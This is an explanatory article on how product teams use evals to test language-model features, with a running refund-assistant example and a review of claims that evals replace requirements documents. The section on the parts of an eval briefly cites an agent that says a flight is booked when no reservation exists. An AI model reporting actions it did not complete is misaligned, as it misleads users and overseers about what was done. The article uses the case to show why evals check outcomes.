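# Evals in product management: defining success before building language-model features

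## What an eval is and where it fits in building a feature

An eval, short for evaluation, is a repeatable test of an AI system. It consists of a set of inputs and a rule for grading the system's outputs. Companies use evals to judge whether a feature that relies on a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it receives) works well enough to release, and whether a later change has improved or broken it. Since about 2024, product leaders at AI companies have argued that writing evals is becoming a core skill for product managers, the people who decide what a product should do, for whom and why.

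According to *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025), product managers' responsibilities vary with their background and their organisation's needs. Their accountability for product decisions is more constant. *AI-Native Product Management* (2026) assigns product managers the work of interpreting ambiguous evidence, framing the product's direction, making the trade-offs and answering for them.

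### Requirements and acceptance criteria

Traditionally, a product manager gives these choices to engineers in a product requirements document (PRD), which describes a planned feature. It comes with acceptance criteria, the conditions that the finished feature must meet before the team accepts it. For an online shop, one criterion might be "Given a paid order that has not shipped, when the customer presses 'Cancel', then the order's status changes to 'cancelled' and the shop refunds the payment." Engineers can turn such a criterion into an automated test almost word for word.

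Product Talk's *AI Evals*, a guide for product teams, illustrates software testing with a function that adds two numbers. If the requirements cover whole numbers, decimals and negatives, an engineer writes a test for each, such as checking that 2 and 3 return 5. The team reruns the tests whenever the code changes, and if they all pass, it can be confident that the function works. The guide gives two reasons why this method fails for language models. The same input can produce different answers, so one successful test proves little. People also tend to give language models tasks with many acceptable answers, some better than others, so there may be no single correct answer to check against.

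### Building on a model that someone else trained

Most product teams that use a language model did not build the model themselves. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who develop such products. Most of them used existing models through a provider's programming interface and trained nothing themselves, apart from some experiments with small models. They therefore had to evaluate the whole system they had built around the model.

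Suppose a team is building an online shop's support assistant, which answers customers' questions and can issue refunds of up to $100. The team starts with a prompt, the instructions sent with every request ("You help customers of this shop; never promise a delivery date"). A retrieval step finds documents relevant to the customer's message, such as the returns policy, and adds them to the model's input. The team also gives the model tools, which are functions that its output can trigger, for looking up an order, verifying the customer's identity, issuing a refund, and passing the case to a member of staff. A surrounding program reads the model's output, carries out any tool call in it, feeds the result back to the model, and repeats these steps until there is a final reply.

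Practitioners call this kind of system an agent. *Evals for AI Agents* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of a training session, points out that each step can fail in a different way. Retrieval may fetch last year's returns policy. The model may call the refund tool with the wrong amount, or get the amount right but explain it in a way that makes the customer angrier.

The team cannot fix these faults in the model itself, but it can rewrite the prompt, supply different documents, split a large request into smaller ones, or switch models. Any of these changes may fix one fault and cause another, so the team runs an eval before and after the change to find out.

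### Why the same request can produce different outputs

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is a setting called temperature. A component called the decoder then picks a token, usually by a random draw that favors likelier tokens. The chosen token becomes part of the input, and the process repeats for the next one.

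*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy version of this for a refund agent with four possible next tokens, each standing for an action.

| Next action | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask a clarifying question | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
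| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

At temperature 1, given the same request, the agent looks up the order in roughly 64 runs out of 100 and refuses the customer outright in about two. Each token depends on the ones before it, and each action on the results of earlier actions, so a different first step can lead to a different refund.

The table suggests lowering the temperature, but identical requests often get different replies even at temperature zero, where the decoder always takes the top-scoring token. Computers round the numbers they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch, which changes with traffic, affects the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the remaining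 variation to these changes in batch size. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit is enough to change which one ranks higher. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives the same explanation and adds that the effect can be large enough to invalidate a benchmark result that ignores it.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured how often outputs changed when identical requests were repeated at temperature zero. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time, and the open model llama3.1-8b less than a tenth of the time. Both are small models from 2024, so the figures may not carry over to current ones. Some current models can't be run at temperature zero. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject any temperature other than the default, and zero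 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models.

Other variation comes from outside the model, such as when an order ships between runs, somebody edits the returns policy, or a database takes too long to respond. Hydari and Iqbal stress that fixing the random draws doesn't remove this variation. To repeat a run exactly, the team would also have to freeze the documents, the tool results and the shop's records.

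### The parts of an eval

In January 2026, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defined terms for testing such systems. A *task* is one test case, with defined inputs and success criteria. For the shop's assistant, a task might consist of a message from a customer whose $60 kettle arrived cracked, a test copy of the order database containing that order, and a list of what has to be true at the end. Each attempt at the task is a *trial*. Since outputs vary, the team runs several trials of each task. The *transcript*, also called a trace, is the complete record of one trial, including the messages, the tool calls and their results.

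Anthropic separates the transcript from the *outcome*, which is the state of the world when the trial ends. A flight-booking agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked" even though the airline's database contains no reservation. A test that checks only the message would pass that trial. A test of the refund assistant likewise needs to check the payment system, because a message confirming a $60 refund doesn't help the customer unless the system has recorded the refund.

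A *grader* is whatever scores a trial, and one task can have several. Anthropic describes three kinds.

- Code can check anything that has a fixed form, such as whether a refund exists in the database and whether it exceeds $100. It is fast and cheap and gives the same verdict every time, but it may reject a good answer that happens to take an unexpected form.
- A second language model, working from written instructions, can grade qualities that no fixed rule captures. Practitioners call it an LLM judge (LLM stands for large language model). It copes with free text, though it costs more than code and makes mistakes of its own.
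- People with the relevant expertise give the most trustworthy grades. They are also slow and expensive, so teams often use them to check the LLM judge and sample the rest.

Product Talk gives an example of which checks code can do and which need judgement. Its writer had used ChatGPT to turn interview transcripts into short stories and wanted to catch any details it had made up. A script checked for made-up quotations by searching the transcript for the exact words. Made-up facts needed an LLM judge, because a false claim can be worded in too many ways for a script to search for.

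Anthropic's sample task for a support agent, which is similar to the shop's assistant, uses both code and an LLM judge as graders. Code checks that the ticket is resolved, the refund went through for no more than $100, the agent verified the customer's identity and sent a confirmation, and the exchange took at most ten turns. The LLM judge decides whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and relied on the policy it had looked up. The team can require every grader to pass, or weight the scores and set a threshold for the total.

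In the same guide, Anthropic warns against requiring a particular sequence of tool calls, since agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designer did not foresee. The identity check looks like a justified exception, because refunding someone who has not proved who they are is a failure even if the database looks correct afterwards, and only the transcript will show it.

A *suite* is a collection of tasks with a common purpose. A support suite, for example, might cover refunds, cancellations and escalations. The *evaluation harness* is the software that runs the suite, records every step and adds up the grades. Teams can buy a harness, borrow one or write their own, and they sometimes have to switch to another. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its hosted Evals platform to shut down on 30 November 2026. Anthropic advises choosing a framework quickly and spending the effort on the tasks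 and criteria, which take more thought than the software.

Many tasks start as failures found during *error analysis*, which means reading a large number of transcripts, noting what went wrong in each, and sorting the notes into kinds of failure. Others come from a *golden dataset*, a curated set of real inputs with examples of good outputs or criteria for them. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) recommends that technical staff and experts in the business build this set together from dozens of examples. It also likens evals to requirements documents, while some people say that evals replace them.

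Product Talk counts customers' ratings and behaviour as a type of eval, whereas Anthropic's guide focuses on automated tests that a team can run during development without real users. The narrower sense is more useful for a product manager because it distinguishes evals from product metrics and A/B tests. Product metrics measure what users or the business do, such as retention or support cost. A/B tests compare the results of giving two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users.

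### Capability evals and regression evals

A score of 30% can be good or alarming, depending on the purpose of the eval suite. A *capability eval* measures what the system can do. Anthropic recommends filling it with tasks the agent struggles with, so that the pass rate starts low and the team has something to work towards. A *regression eval* checks that the system still handles what it handled before. Its pass rate should stay near 100%, and a drop means something has broken.

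Suppose the shop wants its assistant to handle a single message that complains about three different orders. The first version succeeds in 6 of 20 trials, a reasonable starting point. After some months and many prompt revisions, it succeeds in nearly all of them. The tasks now offer little guidance on what to improve, but they can still show when a change makes the assistant worse, and in Anthropic's phrase they can "graduate" into the regression suite.

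Regression evals matter especially to teams that use another company's model, because the model can change even when the team changes nothing. Anthropic's migration guide says that Claude Opus 5 gives longer replies by default than Claude Opus 4.8, and that instructions to double-check its work, which helped earlier models, make it check too much. A support assistant switched to the new model could therefore become long-winded even if its prompt stayed the same.

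### Construct, measurement, metric and criterion

Van der Maden and colleagues use terms from measurement theory to separate four decisions that a statement like "The assistant scored 90% on accuracy" can hide. The *construct* is the quality of interest, such as accuracy or helpfulness. The *measurement* is the way of observing it, such as an automated check, a user's rating, or an expert's opinion. A *metric* is a measurement that produces a number. The *criterion* is the standard the result must meet.

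Their illustration takes accuracy as the construct, the F1 score as the metric and "F1 above 0.95" as the criterion. The F1 score suits tasks in which a system has to pick certain items out of a larger pile. It combines precision (P), the share of the system's picks that are right, with recall (R), the share of the right items that it found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose 1,000 customers write to the shop and 50 of them want a refund. The assistant treats 50 messages as refund requests and is right about 45. Precision and recall are both 0.9, so the F1 score is also 0.9, which falls short of 0.95. Yet the assistant has sorted 990 of the 1,000 messages correctly, because most were easy to recognize as not being refund requests. A team that counted correct messages would report 99%. Many people would call that number "accuracy" too, which is one reason the quality and the number are easy to mix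 up. Van der Maden and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which practitioners, asked about their goals for quality, named a metric.

Standards also apply at two levels. A *success criterion* states what an output or result must be like to count as good, for example that the refund equals the amount the returns policy allows. A *pass mark* is the share of cases that must meet the criterion before the team accepts the feature, say 98 in 100. The metric doesn't determine either one. As van der Maden and colleagues observe, setting a threshold reflects a view of what performance is acceptable. For the shop, a 98% pass mark means accepting up to two wrong refunds in every 100 test cases. A product manager might well accept 90% for warmth of tone but refuse to release an assistant that paid out more than $100 in even one trial.

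## The argument that product managers should write evals

Since late 2024, a growing number of people in the AI industry have said that product managers should set the standards for language-model features and should therefore learn to write evals. In 2024, advocates described writing evals as a useful skill, but by 2026 some wanted evals to replace the requirements document.

### How the claim developed

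In October 2024 Kevin Weil and Mike Krieger, then the chief product officers of OpenAI and Anthropic, gave a joint interview at the Lenny and Friends Summit, a conference for people who build products. According to Recall's *A conversation with Kevin Weil (OpenAI CPO), Mike Krieger (Anthropic CPO)* (2024), an automatic summary of the recording, they called writing evals a core skill for product managers and said that the quality of an AI feature now depended on how well its product manager had done the evals and prompts. Anthropic already tested for the skill in job interviews by asking candidates to turn a poor eval into a good one and show their reasoning. Too few people could do it, so the company also set up a boot camp for its own product managers.

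On 8 April 2025 Aman Khan, director of product at the AI company Arize AI, published *Beyond vibe checks*, a guide for product managers (PMs). Khan (2025) said that writing good evals was fast becoming "the defining skill for AI PMs in 2025 and beyond". Khan imagined a team that builds a trip-planning agent, tries some common requests by hand and sees nothing wrong. After the launch, the agent books trips to San Diego for people who wanted San Francisco, and the team finds out from its support queue.

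Weil returned to the subject that spring in an interview on Lenny's Podcast, *OpenAI’s CPO on how AI changes must-have skills, moats, coding, startup playbooks*. The interview's summary gives a reason that has more to do with design than with testing. A model may succeed at one task 99.95% of the time and at another 60% of the time, and a team should build a different product in each case. At 99.95%, the shop could let its assistant send refunds without approval. At 60%, the assistant might draft a decision for staff to approve, which could still save time. A product manager needs to know the success rate to choose sensibly between these designs.

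The comparison of evals with product requirements documents (PRDs) spread later in 2025. Brendan Foody of Mercor, a company that supplies expert workers to AI developers, wrote on X that "evals are the new PRDs". Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evals, took up the phrase in September in the Lenny's Podcast episode *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders* (2025), applying it to the written instructions for an LLM judge. According to the Lenny's Podcast summary, good instructions become a requirements document that keeps testing the product. OpenAI's primer for business leaders made a milder comparison in November, on the grounds that evals and requirements documents both make vague goals explicit. Anthropic's guide of January 2026 encouraged product managers to contribute test cases themselves.

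The boldest versions came from Braintrust, which sells software for running evals. Its chief executive, Ankur Goyal, said in early 2026 that "the modern PRD is an eval", in an interview that Aakash Gupta published as *Evals are the new PRD*. In March his colleague Bhatawdekar (2026), in a piece also titled *Evals are the new PRD*, argued that evals should replace the PRD and serve as "the spec, the acceptance criteria, and the roadmap all at once". Bhatawdekar also quotes Weil as calling evals "the most important thing a PM can do in the AI era", but gives no source. The summaries of Weil's two interviews include only the more modest claim that evals are becoming a core skill. By July the trade publication Mind the Product had published its own *Evals are the new PRD* (2026), in which a product manager defended a narrower version of the claim based on experience on one team.

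These writers differ in emphasis, but most of them rely on some form of the same argument:

1. An AI feature's behaviour comes from a model, and nobody can specify that behaviour line by line.
2. Prose requirements such as "helpful and concise" fit many different behaviours, good and bad.
3. A set of graded examples states the requirement more exactly, and the team can run it.
4. The people closest to users should decide what goes into that set, and product managers are such people.

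### What prose can still specify

With ordinary software, a product manager could describe what a feature was for and leave engineers to work out the exact behaviour and testers to catch misunderstandings. The Mind the Product article argues that this arrangement fails for AI because thousands of different output patterns can satisfy the same stated intent, and most are not what the product manager meant.

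That describes the model fairly, but the model is only one part of the product. An engineer can write the shop's refund tool so that it rejects any amount above $100, whatever the model outputs. A traditional acceptance criterion covers that rule, and an ordinary software test checks it. Teams do build such limits. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) surveyed Microsoft staff who were adding language models to products, and 44% reported using extensive guardrails, such as rules that check the format of a model's output. Teams need evals for whatever they leave to the model, and they have some choice about how much that is.

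The complaint about vague prose is also right, though limited. Suppose the assistant writes, "I've refunded $60 to your card, and you can keep the kettle." That reply is helpful and concise even if the customer bought the kettle three years ago and the returns policy allows no refund. An engineer who had only those two adjectives to work from could not tell whether the reply was a mistake.

However, the product manager could write a better sentence, such as "Refund only what the returns policy allows, and say when the money will arrive." "Helpful and concise" is vague, but evals can be vague too, because an LLM judge works from written instructions. Khan, in *How AI PMs and AI Engineers Collaborate on Evals*, gives a sample judge prompt for refund requests. One of its criteria, scored from 0 to 5, is "Professional yet warm?", which is hardly more exact than "helpful and concise". The product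 manager in the same sample supplies far more informative examples, with "Refunds are against our policy" marked as too rigid and "Sure thing! Money back!" as too casual. But the engineer's finished prompt leaves these examples out, so the judge would have to guess what the product manager considers too rigid or too casual.

### Whether graded examples can be the specification

Bhatawdekar illustrates the alternative with a feature that turns cooking videos into recipes. Bhatawdekar replaces the instruction to "be helpful and accurate" in the requirements document with three checks. An LLM judge checks that the ingredients come before the steps. Code searches the recipe for every ingredient mentioned in the video. A second LLM judge looks for short sentences that a cook can scan. The product manager then hands the eval to the engineers and tells them to "make this number go up".

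The engineers now know much more about what the product manager wants, and they can check every new version against it. But a recipe could pass all three checks and still call for a tablespoon of salt where the cook in the video used a teaspoon. The sentence "quantities must match the video" would have ruled that out, along with many other errors that nobody had thought of yet. A general rule in prose is less exact than examples and checks, but it covers more cases, and a team that discards the prose loses that coverage.

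Goyal accepts that a product will often pass its eval and still be bad. He says the product manager should then improve the eval, and he sees this as an advantage because product managers previously had no such direct way to influence quality. This is a sensible way to work, but at any time the eval tests only for failures the team has already found or imagined, which is less than most people expect from a specification.

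According to Mind the Product, thirty examples are enough to catch obvious regressions but too few to show that a system works. For example, suppose one customer in fifty asks the shop to split a refund between two cards. If the team picks 30 past messages at random, the chance that none of them contains such a request is 0.98^30, or about 55%. With 100 messages, the chance falls to 13%. A team can do better than random by looking for unusual requests, but only for the kinds it knows about.

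A serious eval therefore takes a lot of work. Husain and Shankar, in *AI Evals: Everything You Need to Know*, recommend reading at least 100 transcripts to find out how a product fails. To build an LLM judge for one kind of failure, they suggest having an expert grade 100 to 200 examples of that kind alone. In their own projects, error analysis and evaluation took 60–80% of development time. Bhatawdekar's advice to begin with one feature and three measurable signals is reasonable, but the result is not a complete account of what the product must do.

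Examples also go out of date as customers start asking for new things, and engineers who keep adjusting a prompt until it passes a fixed set may end up with a prompt that does little else well. The Mind the Product article recommends regularly replacing old examples with new ones from real use. It adds that an outdated dataset is harder to notice than an outdated requirements document, because a feature can keep scoring well on it.

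### Why and for whom

The same writer's team needed more than a dataset. It had three or four full-time engineers, plus a product manager and a designer who both had other duties. The product manager started writing requirements documents in February. By April most were unfinished, and few people were reading the finished ones, because the engineers were shipping new features daily. One engineer began a golden dataset of images, some that followed the customer's brand rules and some that clearly broke them, and the team could test each change against it. But in regular reviews the engineers kept asking for sharper direction on what to build next, which the dataset could not provide. The writer's solution was to keep a short, mostly visual overview of what the product is, whom it serves and what comes next, and to use the dataset to define acceptable output.

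This is more convincing than arguing for outright replacement. Bhatawdekar matches each part of a requirements document to something in an eval. Some of the matches are good, such as acceptance criteria with grading instructions and functional requirements with test scenarios. But Bhatawdekar also turns the priorities on a roadmap into "regression thresholds", the minimum scores a release must reach. The shop can't use a minimum score for refunds to decide whether to work on cancellations or exchanges next. An engineer also couldn't learn from graded replies, however many there were, that the shop built the assistant to give its staff more time for lost parcels. An engineer who knows that will make different choices in cases the examples don't cover.

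A better argument for putting effort into evals is that they can outlast the system they were written for. Goyal points out that a team may replace its model or its agent framework within months. If the team has recorded users' goals as data and scoring rules, it can reuse them to test the next system. A well-written requirements document would also remain useful after the change, but somebody would have to read it and check the new system by hand.

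### Who is closest to the users

Goyal's case for product managers depends on how different the people who build a product are from the people who use it. Engineers who make coding tools are making them for other engineers, and many such tools have no product manager. This is how he explains why the makers of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reportedly did without formal evals early on. Healthcare is the opposite case. Goyal's parents are both doctors, and he says he understands almost nothing when they talk about their work. He expects engineers at a company that builds software for doctors to be similarly lost, and the product manager to connect what the engineers are building to what doctors and patients experience.

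If the problem is that engineers don't understand medicine, the example arguably supports having a doctor grade the outputs. A product manager may understand doctors better than the engineers do and still fail to notice a dangerous dose. Husain puts expertise before job title. In a transcript of the September 2025 episode (Lenny's Podcast, 2025), he advises teams to appoint one person who knows the field and whose taste they trust, adding, "Oftentimes, it is the product manager." He is describing what often happens, and his advice would apply equally to a nurse or a lawyer.

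This local knowledge can be quite mundane. Husain and Shankar worked through transcripts from an assistant for property managers, and in one of them the assistant offered a virtual tour. Shankar said on Lenny's Podcast that ChatGPT would find nothing wrong if asked to check that transcript for errors. Husain spotted the error because he knew that the company did not offer virtual tours. A product manager would probably know that too, as would a letting agent and perhaps the engineer who built the booking system.

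Other people bring skills that product managers may lack. Some of the Microsoft teams that Nahar and colleagues interviewed asked linguists to help define quality, and a third of survey respondents had involved data scientists in writing tests. One interviewee said a research background helped because engineers often expected every case in an eval to pass, as in a software test, whereas a researcher could learn about the system's limits from 63 failures. Product Talk's *Lessons from 9 AI Product Teams* describes how former teachers shaped the standards for quality at eSpark, an education company. The company's product designer and director of learning design, neither of them an engineer, began writing eval code in Python with help from a language model.

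The premise that people close to users should set the criteria is fairly sound, but it doesn't imply that product managers in particular should do so. For the shop's assistant, the best judge of a refund amount is probably whoever handles difficult returns. The product manager has a stronger claim to decide how many wrong refunds the shop can tolerate, since that means weighing customers' interests against cost and delay, and product managers are already responsible for such choices.

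### One decision-maker or several

Advocates disagree about how many people should decide. Husain has favoured a single expert since at least October 2024, when Willison (2024) summarised his method in *Creating a LLM-as-a-Judge that drives business results*. The expert reads each output, gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the AI achieved the desired outcome, and writes a critique explaining the answer. Husain prefers one expert because one person's grades are more consistent. He and Shankar, who call this person a "benevolent dictator", also argue that if every transcript needs a committee meeting, the team will soon stop reading transcripts. Bhatawdekar also wants a small group, arguing that more voices produce unfocused compromises.

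OpenAI recommends broader ownership, shared among domain experts, technical leads and other stakeholders, and says nobody should ask a technical team to judge alone what best serves customers. The Mind the Product writer warns product managers against keeping the dataset to themselves, because engineers would then have to wait for product as they once did for requirements documents. On the writer's team, engineers set up the dataset in the form that suited them, and product people chose the criteria and the unusual cases.

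In Khan's more detailed division, the product manager's job includes choosing the golden dataset, naming the qualities to measure and deciding which failures are unacceptable. The engineer builds graders that measure those things reliably and cheaply. They decide together why the measurements matter to the business. Khan also has them grade examples side by side. A product manager may mark a reply as unhelpful because it ignores the customer's frustration, while the engineer passes it because the facts are right. The team can then agree on a standard before writing it into a grader. If the people reading a grader's results later disagree with them, a domain expert chosen in advance decides.

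These sessions show a weakness in relying on one judge. A single person can be consistently wrong. If the shop's returns manager has a habit of granting refunds that the policy forbids, every grade will reflect the habit, and there will be no disagreement to reveal it. Husain and Shankar do allow for exceptions. A company that works across several fields or cultures may need more than one grader, and should then measure how far they agree beyond what chance would produce. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

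κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two people at the shop each pass 90 of the same 100 replies, and give the same verdict on 88 of them. Two people who each passed 90% at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is only 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33. Despite this agreement, the two people at the shop may well have different ideas of a good reply. A quick compromise for a small team is to let one person decide and have a colleague grade a few dozen of the same cases without seeing the verdicts.

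People can also contribute test cases without having to decide what counts as a correct result. Anthropic's guide suggests that a dedicated team maintain the testing software while product teams and domain experts supply most of the tasks. It recommends that product managers, customer success managers and salespeople add tasks directly, using Claude Code to write the files. At the shop, a support worker who noticed the assistant refunding the wrong order could turn the conversation into a task that afternoon. Someone would still have to decide what the assistant should have done, and teams often struggle to agree even on their goals.

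### What the advocates sell

Most of these advocates have something to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models, and customers who can't get good results will buy less. OpenAI begins its primer by acknowledging that some organisations have struggled to get the results they expected from AI. Braintrust sells an eval platform, so Goyal and Bhatawdekar are recommending their own product category. Khan works for Arize AI and discloses that he contributes to Phoenix, its open-source eval tool. Both of his articles also promote his courses.

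Husain and Shankar's course is a sizeable business. Lenny's Podcast introduced it in September 2025 as the most popular course on the subject, with more than 2,000 students. According to the pair's FAQ, they have now taught more than 5,000 engineers and product managers. One edition, Husain's *Evals FAQ*, advertised a 35% discount. The podcast has also helped spread the claim, and its episode pages carry a warning that the host may be an investor in the companies discussed.

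The advice may still be right. People who teach thousands of practitioners or run software for hundreds of companies see many more evals than a typical product manager does, and some of them acknowledge the limits of what they know. Husain and Shankar, for example, describe their FAQ as "sharp opinions" about what works in most cases. But their evidence comes mainly from teams that had already decided to invest in evals and often paid for help, so it can't show how those teams would have done with a good requirements document and careful manual checking instead.

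### How far practice matches the claim

The most detailed account of practice comes from one company, Microsoft, early in the period. Nahar and colleagues interviewed 26 people there, then emailed a survey to 12,878 others. They received 332 responses (under 3%), of which only 182 concerned work on language models. People who cared about the subject may have been more likely to answer. The figures below are the shares of respondents who had tried each practice, whether or not they found it useful.

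| Practice | Share who had tried it |
|---|---|
| Defining their own metrics with experts, over several rounds | 57% |
| Using a language model to grade subjective qualities | 51% |
| Setting team standards for evaluation | 49% |
| Writing clear grading rubrics | 34% |
| Involving data scientists in writing tests | 34% |
| Running evals automatically on a schedule | 30% |

More respondents had used a language model as a grader than had established clear rubrics, so some teams were probably automating judgements they had not yet defined. One interviewee said the hardest part had been answering "What is a bug?", which had started many arguments. Product managers mostly have a minor role in the study, which lists its interviewees as engineers, data scientists, managers and a researcher. In one team, a data scientist developed the metrics, and the team then explained them to the product manager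 and asked for feedback, which is nearly the reverse of what advocates recommend. The study dates from 2024, before most of the advice in this section existed, so it describes how teams worked before that advice rather than how they work now.

Most of the later figures come from companies with an interest in them. Goyal said in early 2026 that Braintrust had many hundreds of customers, that tens of thousands of organisations were using its product, and that people were running about ten times as many evals on it as a year earlier. These figures show that evals were spreading quickly, at least among Braintrust's users, but not who was writing the evals. Goyal did say that he had not expected product managers to become so involved.

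There is even less evidence on hiring. Anthropic tests for the skill in an interview exercise, but Anthropic builds models, and a bank or a retailer may want different things from a product manager. The evidence is mixed even at OpenAI. The summary of Weil's interview on Lenny's Podcast calls evals a critical skill, but it mentions high agency and comfort with ambiguity when describing what OpenAI looks for in product managers.

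OpenAI launched its hosted Evals platform in 2024. In October 2025, *Introducing AgentKit* (OpenAI, 2025) announced new Evals tools for building datasets and grading an agent's transcripts. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI systems for weaknesses. On 3 June it told developers that Evals would close. OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled existing evals to become read-only on 31 October and the platform to shut down a month later.

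OpenAI gave no direct reason for the closure. Its migration guide comes closest to one, recommending Promptfoo as a more flexible and portable way to run evals, which teams can keep beside their application code (OpenAI, 2026). The company continued to promote evals. In July it was advertising a live class on them, OpenAI Academy's *Builder Bootcamp* (2026), and its documentation for the closing platform still called writing evals "an essential component" of building reliable applications.

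The change does matter for product managers, because the old platform let people set up evals and view the results in a browser dashboard. Promptfoo keeps an eval in a configuration file, and users run it by typing commands or as an automatic step in the engineers' release process. A product manager who is comfortable with a coding agent can manage that, as the eSpark team did with Python, but others will need an engineer to make changes. The team must also rebuild its graders. OpenAI warns that scores may not match across the two systems, so someone has to check the new graders before anyone relies on them. At the shop, a person who knows the returns policy would compare the new verdicts with the old ones.

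## How evals differ from product metrics and public benchmarks

When a grader agrees with the person who knows the returns policy, the team has good reason to think the grader applies the shop's standard. To learn whether meeting that standard brings customers back or saves the staff time, the team still has to measure what customers do. In its primer, OpenAI presents evals as an extension of key performance indicators (KPIs), the product metrics managers use to steer a business. It also says that for products used outside the company, evals complement A/B tests rather than replace them.

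| Method | What it measures | Unit | When the result arrives | Decision it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eval | Whether outputs meet the team's criteria | One trial of a task | Minutes or hours, before release | Whether a change is ready for customers |
| Software test | Whether code does exactly what its author specified | One function or rule | Seconds or minutes, before release | Whether to accept a code change |
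| Product metric | What customers or the business do | A customer, an order or a week | Days to months after release | Which problem to work on next |
| A/B test | The difference a change makes to a product metric | One customer, assigned at random | Days or weeks after the test starts | Whether to keep the change |
| User rating | Whether a customer who chose to respond liked a reply | One rated reply | From the first day, for a few replies | Which transcripts to read first |
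| Public benchmark | How well a model does a fixed set of tasks that outsiders chose | One model | Often before the team has tried the model | Which models to shortlist |

Evals are quick because they need no customers. Anthropic says that an A/B test takes days or weeks and requires enough traffic, and a small shop may wait longer. Suppose 20% of customers who ask for a refund write again about the same order within a week, and the team hopes a new prompt will bring this down to 18%. A common rule of thumb gives the number of customers the test needs in each group:

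n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average of the two rates (0.19) and d is the difference between them (0.02). The team needs about 6,200 customers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If 200 customers a day ask for refunds, the test will take about two months. An eval can compare the two prompts in an afternoon, but only on requests the team has chosen.

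That choice of requests matters because customers react to the assistant. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a benchmark gives every model the same fixed prompts, whereas in an A/B test each model and its users produce the prompts together. If a new version of the shop's assistant asks for a photo of the damage, customers will start sending photos. An eval built from last year's messages contains no photos, so it can't show how well the assistant handles them. Some teams have a second language model play the customer and respond to what the assistant writes, but perhaps not as a real customer would.

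Ratings come from real customers, but only from those who choose to leave them. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 customers are satisfied and 1% of them leave a rating, while 10% of the 1,000 dissatisfied customers do. The shop receives 90 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, so more than half the ratings are negative even though 90% of customers were satisfied. Ratings can also make the assistant look better than it is. A customer who receives a $60 refund that the policy forbids has good reason to press thumbs-up.

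### When the eval score and the product metric disagree

Suppose a new prompt raises the share of refund requests the assistant handles correctly from 80% to 95%, but the shop's retention (here, the share of customers who buy again within three months) doesn't change. The team may wonder whether the improvement was real.

The effect on retention could have been too small to detect. Suppose 2,000 of the shop's 100,000 customers ask for a refund, and the new prompt gives 300 of them a correct result they would not otherwise have had. If a correct result makes a customer 10 percentage points more likely to buy again, the shop keeps 30 extra customers. With retention at about 40%, chance alone would typically move the number of returning customers by about 150 in either direction, which would hide a gain of 30.

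Another possible explanation is that the eval measured something customers don't care about. Most of the gain may have come from a criterion about explaining the policy clearly, when customers only wanted their money. Retention would stay flat in that case too. The team can distinguish between the two explanations with a metric more directly tied to the feature, such as the share of refund customers who have to write again about the same order. If that share falls, the better answers are helping customers, even though the effect on retention is too small to detect.

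A product metric can also improve while the service gets worse. Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 refund requests a week and passes 300 of them to staff. A new version asks for an order number, a photo and a reason before it offers to transfer the customer, and the number of transfers falls to 180. A manager who tracks support costs sees a 40% improvement. But the assistant settled the cases of only 30 of the 120 customers who no longer reach staff, and the other 90 gave up.

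An eval that checks the payment system could expose this problem, because customers who were owed a refund would not have one. It would miss the problem if every test customer patiently answered every question and got the refund, so the eval needs some who leave after the third question. In live use, the team can track the share of conversations that end with no refund, no explained refusal and no transfer to staff. That share rises when customers give up, so it is useful to track alongside the number of support contacts.

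### Checking that an eval predicts an outcome

A sensible first check is whether the eval resembles real use. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running the same automatic checks before release and in live use, where unexpected failures can appear. If the shop's refunds match the policy in 97% of eval trials but only 90% of live conversations, the eval's tasks are probably easier than customers' real requests.

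Next, the team could grade last month's conversations and see whether customers whose conversations passed were less likely to write again. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it can mislead, because a customer with a simple request is more likely both to get a good answer and to be satisfied. The grades would then predict repeat contacts even if improving the answers had no effect on whether customers wrote again.

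*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) proposes a stricter test for evals used in release decisions. A change in the eval score should predict a change in the outcome, across many comparable changes to the product. A team that has run A/B tests on past changes can compare how far each one moved the eval score with how far it moved the outcome. If the two have moved together, the team can use the score to sort new changes into those to ship, those to drop and those that still need an A/B test.

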